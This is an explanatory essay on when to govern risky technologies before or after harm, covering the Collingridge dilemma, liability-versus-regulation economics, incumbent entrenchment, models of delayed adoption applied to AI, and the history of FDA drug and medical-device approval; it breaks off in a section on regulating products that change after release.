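# Governing transformative technologies before or after harm, and slowing risky development without entrenching incumbents

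## Acting before harm or after it: the choice, the instruments and the economics

Anticipatory governance means rules, reviews and preparations that exist before a technology is in wide use or has caused the harm people fear. After-the-fact governance responds to harm that has happened, through lawsuits, recalls, fines and new laws. Most industries face a mix of the two. In many countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until an authority has approved it, and patients can still sue over it afterwards. Most software has gone on sale without prior approval, and legislators have regulated it later or not at all.

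Acting before harm and acting after it both go wrong in predictable ways. Officials who act early do so with little knowledge, and their rules may protect existing firms from competition or give a government power over an industry that it later abuses. If officials wait, injured people may be unable to collect compensation, or the harm may be impossible for any court to undo. The argument is old in chemicals, energy and biology. It has intensified over artificial intelligence, to the point that in 2026 a call to slow the field came from inside the industry.

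### The timing problem

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known statement of the dilemma of control, or Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then firms have sunk capital into the technology, customers rely on it, and many people earn their living from it.

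*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that little is known about a technology's effects early on because they become evident only as people build products with it, deploy them, scale them up and work them into the economy. Waiting therefore usually reveals little if nobody is using the technology.

Collingridge assumed that people would go on being wrong about new technologies, and he looked for ways to make their mistakes less costly rather than for better forecasts. He called a decision corrigible when a mistake can be found quickly and corrected at low cost. Genus and Stirling collect the practical advice from his books, which includes keeping more than one technical option open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, even if some economies of scale are lost. Where nobody can tell what a correction would cost, the advice is to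 choose the option with low fixed costs, because a mistake then strands less capital. Collingridge also listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology will resist correction. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle with those signs in mind.

AI's results on this test look mixed. A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot within hours if it runs the chatbot on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it has published for anyone to run and change. The data centres used for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, show all four of Collingridge's signs.

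When the first mistake would be a catastrophe, Collingridge offers only a blunt rule, which is to avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. That rule is hard to follow when firms or states are racing one another. Collingridge himself counts competition among the obstacles to control, because rivals tend to perfect one technology and stop exploring the alternatives. He also says little about politics. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence stronger interests.

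One of his less quoted ideas softens the dilemma. Officials who know almost nothing about a new technology may still know a fair amount about the class of decisions it belongs to. Governments have already made such decisions about medicines, reactors, recombinant DNA and personal data. The same four questions apply to each: what people knew when they made the rule, how the rule affected risk, how it affected newcomers, and who could say no.

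### Two defaults and a programme of preparation

The precautionary principle leans towards early restraint while knowledge is still lacking. Its most familiar wording comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under that wording, as given in the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This is milder than the principle's reputation suggests, because it does not require a ban and covers only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoter has shown that it is safe.

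The opposite default is "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and sell new things without asking first, and the law deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who champions the idea, treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. In his view, the dilemma also assumes that the solution is to control technology in advance.

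The same entry quotes a critic for whom precaution "leads in no direction at all", because inaction carries risks too. A regulator who keeps dangerous drugs off the market may also keep useful ones off, and patients can die for lack of a useful drug as well as from a dangerous one. This objection seems right against the strong version of the principle. It is weaker against the Rio wording, because one error is often easier to reverse than the other. Delaying a useful product by a year forfeits roughly a year of its benefits, while some harms are permanent. Permissionless innovation is most attractive where mistakes are small and visible and the people who make them can pay for the damage. Much of the economics of regulation is an attempt to define those conditions more exactly.

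A third approach is to prepare without yet deciding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich democracies, published a framework for anticipatory governance of emerging technologies in 2024, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, applied it to AI. It has five elements:

- Guiding values: principles that designers and policymakers agree on early and build into the technology, such as privacy and transparency.
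- Strategic intelligence: monitoring of incidents and weak signals, together with structured study of possible futures.
- Stakeholder engagement: informing, consulting and working with the people concerned.
- Agile regulation: rules that officials can revise quickly. One example is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products under supervision with temporary legal relief.
- International co-operation: common definitions and standards, so that national rules do not contradict one another.

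This answers about half of Collingridge's dilemma. Incident monitoring and sandboxes address ignorance of a technology's effects, but the power to change course gets much less attention. Perset and colleagues sort engagement into informative, consultative and collaborative kinds, none of which lets affected people refuse. Collingridge went further in a later book, quoted by Genus and Stirling, where he called for co-ordination between "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto".

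### The instruments

Approval before sale, also called licensing or pre-market approval, bars a firm from selling a product until a public authority has judged it acceptable. The firm has to produce the evidence, and if the authority does nothing, the product stays off the market.

An audit is an outside check of whether a firm's safety practices exist and work as the firm describes them. It normally doesn't block anything by itself. Its effect depends on who sees the result, what they can do about it, and how much the auditor relies on the firm for future business.

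Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) distinguishes two basic rules. Strict liability makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the courts require. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Although lawsuits come after harm, a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

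Stakeholder review gives affected people, such as residents, workers or users, a formal say before a project or product goes ahead. Its effect depends heavily on whether that say is a hearing, a vote or a veto.

A moratorium halts an activity until a set date or until some condition is met. Scientists and firms can adopt one voluntarily, and governments can impose one.

A waiting period is a narrower measure that bars everyone from using a new product for a stated purpose for a fixed time after it is created (in AI, after a company has trained a new model). Other work continues during that time. A waiting period is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance or spread of a technology's capabilities without stopping it.

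### When lawsuits are enough

If every firm expected to pay in full for the harm it caused, there would be little need for regulation. Each firm would weigh the cost of a precaution against the damages it would avoid, and would choose the precautions that are best for society. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine how far real cases depart from this ideal, and so whether liability or regulation is the better tool.

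The choice between regulation and liability depends first on who knows more about the risk. A firm usually understands its own product better than an official does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. In some fields an agency knows more, because it collects reports from a whole industry and may see a hazard that no single company can.

The second condition is whether the firm could pay for the harm. Firms often put at risk far more than they own. Lawyers and economists call these firms judgment-proof because a court judgment against them cannot recover the full loss.

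Victims may also never sue. The harm may be hard to trace to its source, as with a cancer that appears decades after exposure, or spread so widely that no victim has lost enough to justify a case.

Administrative cost is the last of the four. In theory, liability has an advantage here because courts and lawyers cost money only when harm occurs, whereas inspectors are also paid in years without harm. That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because liability is expensive to administer when harm does occur. In his 2008 entry, Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

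A firm's ability to pay for harm can matter a great deal. For example, a firm might have $1 billion in assets and a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Firm's expected payment | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

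The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $200 million and avoids $500 million of harm. But the firm can lose no more than the $1 billion it has, so the precaution lowers its expected payment only from $10 million to $5 million. It would be spending $200 million to save $5 million. Liability alone therefore does not induce the firm to act, even if the courts work perfectly and every victim sues.

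Under strict liability, the firm would need about $40 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, since half a percent of $40 billion is $200 million. If the courts treated the precaution as the required standard of care, a negligence rule would start to work at about $20 billion, because a firm that complied would owe nothing and so avoid the full 1% risk of losing its assets. In this respect negligence is the stronger rule, although it appears softer. Its drawback is that the careful firm pays nothing towards the $500 million of expected harm that remains, and so has no reason to do less of the risky activity. A low chance of being sued also weakens the incentive to take precautions. A firm rich enough to pay the full $100 billion would still skip the precaution if it thought the chance of having to pay was below 40%. Courts can correct for that by raising damages when injurers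 often escape liability, but only against firms that can afford the larger sum.

Shavell lists several remedies for the judgment-proof problem. The law can hold a richer party liable for harm that another party causes, as when an employer pays for the acts of its employees. It can also require minimum assets from anyone who enters the activity, threaten individuals with prison, or regulate safety directly. Another possibility is a tax on expected harm. If the firm in the example had to pay the expected harm every time it took the risk, the precaution would cut its bill from $1 billion to $500 million, so it would take the precaution. But a tax authority would have to estimate the 1%, and nobody has that estimate for a new technology.

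The choice need not be all or nothing. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out how the two fit together. A firm spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best x makes the total x + p(x)h as small as possible. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises a different total:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

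Here y is the firm's assets and q is the chance of a suit. If q is 1 and y is at least h, the two totals are the same and liability gives the ideal result. Otherwise the firm behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is. Its care still rises with the harm until the harm exceeds its assets, and then stops rising.

A regulator in this model cannot observe the harm each firm might do, so it must set one standard for all, and the best one suits the average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous firms spend too little. Regulation beats liability if suits are unlikely enough, if firms' assets are small enough, or if firms pose similar risks. When the threat of a suit is weakened but still has some effect, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because fear of damages will lead the more dangerous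 firms to exceed it. Liability adds nothing for firms with almost nothing to lose, so the regulator must rely on the standard alone.

In the 1984 article, Shavell judged that actual practice broadly follows this logic, with the law leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI does not fit clearly into either category. The largest harms people fear from it would exceed any developer's assets, and victims of a cyberattack, for example, might struggle to trace it to the model the attacker used. Both points favour regulation. But developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which counts against detailed rules. Where developers themselves do not understand the risk, liability also loses much of the advantage of relying on their knowledge.

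### How a rule can protect the firms it binds

Entrenchment is the protection of established firms from competition, whether or not anyone intends it. Rules made in advance can produce it in several ways, most simply by imposing fixed costs that take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose that the lawyers, tests, documentation and staff needed to comply cost $20 million whatever a firm's size. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million, which could easily be more than its profit. The smaller company's burden is 500 times heavier relative to revenue, so the larger one might reasonably welcome the rule despite its own costs.

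New rules often exempt existing products or firms, a practice called grandfathering, because closing them down would be costly and they have lobbyists. Newcomers must then meet a standard that their established rivals never met. The exemption can also reduce safety by keeping older and perhaps more dangerous products in use for longer.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. This rarely requires bribery. An agency may rely on the industry for information, recruit from it and lose staff to it, and end up sharing its view of what is reasonable. Collingridge worried about a version of this among scientists. According to Genus and Stirling, he called it the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Because one expert dominated the field, there was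 little to correct the error.

Privileged access to officials can favour incumbents even when the regulator is honest. To write a competent rule, officials consult people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the leading firms. Those firms learn early what the rule will require and can steer it towards practices they already follow, while a start-up may not hear of the rule until it is published. Government access to unreleased products can create similarly close ties between officials and the firms developing them.

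The last channel is an agreement among rivals to slow down. The rivals may be sincere about safety, but the agreement still relieves each of them of competitive pressure from the others. Outsiders cannot easily tell such an agreement from a cartel, especially if the parties also decide who may join.

Liability also affects large and small firms differently, but its bias is nearly the reverse of regulation's. In the worked example, the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make a firm with more than $40 billion in assets take the $200 million precaution, but not a firm with $1 billion. A company with $100 million would save only half a million dollars in expected damages by taking it. So the small firms that are hurt most by the fixed cost of regulation are also deterred least by lawsuits. Exempting them from regulation protects competition but leaves them to liability, which works worst on them.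 That is a fair trade if they pose small risks, but if a small firm can do $100 billion of harm, it makes more sense to base the rule on the size of the risk than on the size of the company. Public testing facilities or subsidised audits could lower the fixed cost itself, at some expense to taxpayers.

### Learning while waiting

Liability and regulation both depend on someone having some idea of the risk. When nobody can yet estimate a technology's dangers, a separate argument for going slowly is that society may learn about them in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this argument mathematically.

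The model's economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. The new technology can serve every sector and improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, which the model treats as a "disaster". If the disaster comes, each sector already using the new technology suffers damage and, with some probability, cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but each year without it makes it less likely that it ever will.

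A planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses should let a sector adopt when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates gₙ and gₒ, and α is the new technology's productivity in the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The bracket is a stuck sector's total future loss, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damages, δ, exceed the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ converts future sums into present ones. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the quality gap widens, so switching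 becomes worthwhile in one sector after another, starting with the least dangerous.

The working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes an initial 20% probability of an eventual disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if there is one, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and an even chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, the economy takes about 40 years to fully adopt a new one that grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

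The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. Damages grow with a technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. And when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, little is lost by postponing them. On the same numbers, the safest sector would still begin adopting the faster-improving technology after about nine years, compared with about 18 for the slower one. The faster-improving technology falls behind only later, because high-damage sectors take longer to adopt it. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. When growth is 3.8%, the discount rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher, and a stuck sector's net damages count about seven times as much in the formula as they do when growth is 2.6%. The figure is better taken as an illustration of the mechanism than as a timetable.

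Without regulation, firms adopt a transformative technology too early, because each counts only the damage it bears itself. The judgment-proof firm is an extreme case, since it would bear a hundredth of the harm it might do. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy, so it would adopt first, although a planner would have it adopt last. A tax on use can correct the timing if the authority can set a different rate for each sector. A uniform tax cannot change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt while barring the dangerous ones until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it is closer to a waiting period than to the supervised trials the term usually describes.

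The case for delay rests on assumptions that a reader could reject. One is that adoption can be hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back at no cost, η would be zero, the right side of the formula would vanish, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. Another is that damages grow with the technology's capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reran the example in the *Online Appendix* with damages that stay fixed as the technology improves, adoption became much quicker and faster growth sped it up, which reverses the paper's most striking result. They think damages that scale with capability fit most of the feared harms from AI better, and for disinformation or cyberattack this is plausible. The model also treats people as neutral towards risk and allows extra output to make up for damage one for one, which is a poor description of human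 extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that if regulation or anything else could prevent misuse, faster adoption might become optimal.

The assumption in the model that most needs scrutiny is that beliefs improve at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The defence is that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in wide use. This is sometimes true, since researchers can test a technology in a laboratory and one country can watch another. But if harm appears only through use, as the early ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma suggests, a country that doesn't adopt the technology learns nothing, and after ten years of waiting its belief is still 20%. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may speed up learning, and suggest future work on experiments in a few sectors. Collingridge would have advised much the same kind of small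 trial, in a sector that can switch back.

Even under the model's assumptions, learning is slow. One year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one from 20% to about 19.2%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8.4%. A delay of months would need another benefit to justify it, such as giving engineers time to find and fix particular faults, which requires someone to spend those months looking for them.

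Waiting can also teach us little because the technology keeps changing. In the model, the only unknown is whether the technology leads to disaster, so every uneventful year is evidence about it. But ten harmless years with one generation of AI may reveal little about a successor with new capabilities. The formula for the optimal tax hints at the same problem. The tax fades away over time only if λ, which also sets the speed of learning, is greater than the growth rate of the technology. If capabilities grow faster than that, the optimal tax eventually rises every year, even if no disaster has occurred.

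## Medicines and medical devices: approval before sale, lawsuits after

Since 1938, American drug companies have needed some form of federal permission to sell a new medicine, so economists have had time to measure the effects. Congress passed the three main laws, in 1938, 1962 and 1976, after particular products had injured or killed people.

### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a proven treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but ran no toxicity tests, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

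Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have confirmed the danger, but no law required Massengill to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for medicines, could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the bottles. The search recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, and the remaining six or so caused all the deaths.

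A bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. It became law in June 1938 with a new requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, even if the agency had been too busy to review it.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused thousands of children in other countries to be born with missing or shortened limbs. It never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and refused the application. Americans still took it, because the 1938 Act exempted experimental drugs, and nobody supervised the experiments. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets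 and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. The doctors were not legally required to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took tablets from this supply early in pregnancy, while the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* gives a national total of 17.

Under the 1962 amendments, a company had to send the FDA its testing plans before giving a drug to people, and had to obtain the patients' consent. It also had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and the FDA now had to approve the drug before anyone could sell it.

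The amendments were only loosely related to the thalidomide disaster. The requirement to prove effectiveness grew out of concerns about high prices and misleading advertising, on which Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings in 1959, but it took the disaster to win enough votes in Congress. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Their argument depends on the strain of rodent used in testing. They may be right about approval, but the new rules on experiments and consent would probably have reduced the number of pregnant women who took the drug.

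### How a product reaches the market now

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies and then asks the FDA to let it test the drug in people. If the agency raises no objection within 30 days, the trials may start. Phase 1 usually tests doses and side effects in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results, and FDA staff weigh the benefits against the risks. After approval, the company must keep reporting serious side effects. The agency can demand further studies, require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

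The burden of proof grew quickly. According to Seidman, the manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Medical devices came under federal review only in 1976, after the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women had used. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) recount that by mid-1975 investigators had linked it to 16 deaths, and that the flood of lawsuits convinced many people that courts could not manage such risks alone. The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes:

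- Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages and examination gloves. Manufacturers generally just register their facilities and follow basic rules on matters such as labelling.
- Class II includes powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes. The manufacturer typically has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.
- Class III includes replacement heart valves and parts of pacemakers. A new type needs full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA spends about 1,200 hours on each application.

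Congress exempted devices already on sale from full approval. To limit the advantage this gave them, it let new devices, even those in Class III, be sold without full approval if they were substantially equivalent to the exempt ones. That exception became the main route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as substantially equivalent and fully approved 32. The 1962 drug law had treated older products more strictly, ordering the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 worked.

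### What the 1962 law did to new drugs

The most famous estimate of the law's cost comes from Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single chemical that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the amendments. He fitted an equation to the years 1948–62 that related new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs, and then projected it forward. The projection was about 41 a year, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

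Having fewer new drugs would not hurt consumers if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if manufacturers had been fooling doctors before 1962, their new drugs would have sold well at first and then lost market share as doctors learned they were ineffective. New chemical entities from 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that there was little waste for the law to prevent. He put the net loss to consumers at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Peltzman described these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the article leaves out the law's effect on drug safety.

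Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticized the equation for omitting the supply of discoveries, so that any decline it cannot explain counts as an effect of the law. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive anyway, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. They cite the economist Stanley Lebergott, who thought the number of venturesome drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

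Britain provides a rough check, because its drug companies were similar but its rules were different. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implied 66% for the later period. Thalidomide harmed many more children in Britain than in America, so fear of another disaster can hardly explain why America fell behind. The law probably had a large effect, though perhaps not quite as large as Peltzman thought. He argued that the British comparison understates the effect, because British firms also dropped drugs that they could not afford to take through American testing.

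Peltzman's claim about waste is harder to accept. It depends on doctors learning from experience which drugs work, and Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled trials. If they don't, a steady market share might only show that doctors stayed equally misinformed. The FDA's review of older drugs also suggests a bigger problem. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although many of these were combinations of ingredients and so outside Peltzman's main count. But Peltzman also looked at the judgements of hospitals and expert panels, and Grabowski and colleagues take that evidence to mean that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective either before or after the law.

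The law also seems to have favoured large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in big multinationals. Larger companies also get faster approvals from the FDA. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, examined 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and considered regulatory capture as a possible reason. They attributed the advantage mainly to reviewers' familiarity with companies that had applied before, and to the favour that early drugs for a disease receive. First-time applicants therefore wait longer even if the FDA has not been captured by the companies it regulates.

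### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices

The 1962 law applied to every new drug at once, so researchers have little to compare its effects against. Devices offer better evidence because the FDA has sometimes moved some types into a lower regulatory class without moving similar ones. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) uses these moves to estimate the effects of strict review.

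The study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved on its own initiative from Class III to Class II, and a larger group, including ventilator tubing, that it moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type, before and after its move, with three sets of devices: types with similar earlier records that were never reclassified, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA reclassified later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which makes it more plausible that the moves caused the later differences.

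| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Patents and device submissions up at least 140% | Patents up 62%, but not statistically clear against the closest matches |
| Firms entering for the first time | Up 600% in device submissions | Up 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

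The 600% rise starts from a tenth of a firm per year, so a typical device type went from about one new firm a decade to about seven. The 32% price fall covers only device types that Rogers could link to outpatient procedures using a language model. When professional medical coders made the links instead, the fall was about 13%.

Small and inexperienced firms gained the most. After a move from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by roughly 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most. Patents also increased most among the firms with the fewest assets after both kinds of move. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of getting a device through the FDA at $24 million for the equivalence route and $75 million for full approval. Companies may overstate the cost of a process they dislike, but even half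 those sums would deter a small firm.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries to the threat of lawsuits, which replaced part of the regulation. In the 1990s a manufacturer could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the Class II rules. Manufacturers whose devices moved to Class I lost this defence, so they could expect to pay more for injuries and had more reason to prevent them. Rogers found no clear improvement in safety when devices moved from Class III to Class II, where manufacturers kept the defence.

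Two further results fit this account. Large firms became much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less and their injury rates improved less. Shavell's judgment-proof problem would predict this difference, and a growing share of injury claims against small firms did end in bankruptcy. Rogers also found no fall in injuries from a later group of devices, which the FDA deregulated in 2015 and whose makers had already lost the legal protection.

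The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) offered a different explanation for an earlier version of the findings. Manufacturers may avoid newer, safer technology because they must show that a device is equivalent to an old one. Removing that requirement would then improve safety whatever happened in court. The 2015 result is evidence against this being the main cause, since those devices were also freed from review and did not become safer, but it is only one episode. Rogers's own account is complicated by a 1996 Supreme Court ruling that clearance by equivalence does not generally block injury claims. Some of the reclassifications in the study came in 1998, so it is uncertain how much protection from lawsuits the makers of those devices still had to lose.

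Older technologies did better after reclassification. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II stops making safety worse once the type is about 30 years old, and that moving one from Class II to I stops doing so at about 63 years. The second figure is uncertain because the link with age was statistically weak in an alternative version of the test. The FDA chose to reclassify devices with relatively good safety records, so the results can't be used to predict what would happen if it stopped reviewing new heart valves. For small firms, Rogers suggests compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on safety.

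### Going first

Companies that introduce a new kind of device face a further disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 34% longer in approval than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. Earlier research on drugs had found the reverse, an advantage for early entrants. Stern estimated that the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay also takes up 16–21% of the time the company can expect to have the market to itself.

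The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines on how it would judge that kind of device. The first applicant apparently waits longer because the agency is unsure what evidence to ask for, and competitors benefit once the agency has worked that out. Small firms are less often the first to apply, as one would expect if they find it harder to survive the wait. Publishing guidelines earlier would help them without lowering safety standards, though officials can hardly write detailed guidance for a product nobody has yet imagined.

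### When approval blocks lawsuits

A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery in 1996. The FDA had given the catheter full Class III approval. The surgeon had used it despite a warning against use in arteries like Riegel's, and inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, alleging defects in the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

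The Supreme Court ruled against them eight to one. The 1976 law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the majority held that a jury verdict against an approved design counts as such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees only the injured patient, whereas the FDA also considers the patients the device helped. Manufacturers also need the FDA's permission to make safety-related changes to an approved device, so a company could not simply redesign its product to satisfy a jury. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

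In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a device's dangers. If a device proves unsafe even though the company followed the rules, the injured patient has no claim over its design, and the 1976 law provides no other compensation.

The painkiller Vioxx is an example of what approval can miss. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes critics who blamed the FDA for being too close to the industry, and others who still complained that it was too slow.

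Trials miss such harms because they are too small and too short. Suppose that 1% of the patients who need a drug would have a heart attack each year without it, and that the drug doubles the rate. In a six-month trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would be about 15 heart attacks in the drug group and seven or eight in the placebo group. Chance could plausibly produce that gap. If ten million people then took the drug for a year, it would cause 100,000 extra heart attacks. Larger and longer trials would find more of these dangers but would also delay useful drugs.

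The drug law has no clause like the one that defeated the Riegels, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over Vioxx. Many similar claims would probably have failed if Vioxx had been an approved Class III device. The Court's argument about juries has some force, since juries may well undervalue benefits they never see. But approval rests on what people knew at the time, and barring lawsuits protects the company even if people later discover that the product is harmful.

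### Approving first and confirming later

Accelerated approval combines the two approaches. The FDA created it in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while promising drugs went through trials. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves an early measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the drug fails that trial, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

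The weak point of accelerated approval is the confirmatory trial that the company must complete after approval. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients may be reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the agency did not remove it from the market until 2023. Congress responded to such delays with a 2022 law that lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and makes withdrawal faster.

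Europe has a similar arrangement called conditional approval. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that more than half of the cancer medicines it followed were still only conditionally approved when the study ended. The median time to a final decision was 4.46 years. Early access can be worth that uncertainty to someone with a fatal illness and no other treatment. The case for early access is weaker for a product that healthy people use, or one that can harm people who never chose to use it.

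### Products that change after release

A pill has the same composition years after its approval, and the law requires an approved heart valve to stay almost exactly as its maker described it, but developers keep updating software. If they had to seek approval for every update, they would delay repairs as well as new features, and known faults would last longer. But without any further approval, the original evidence would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

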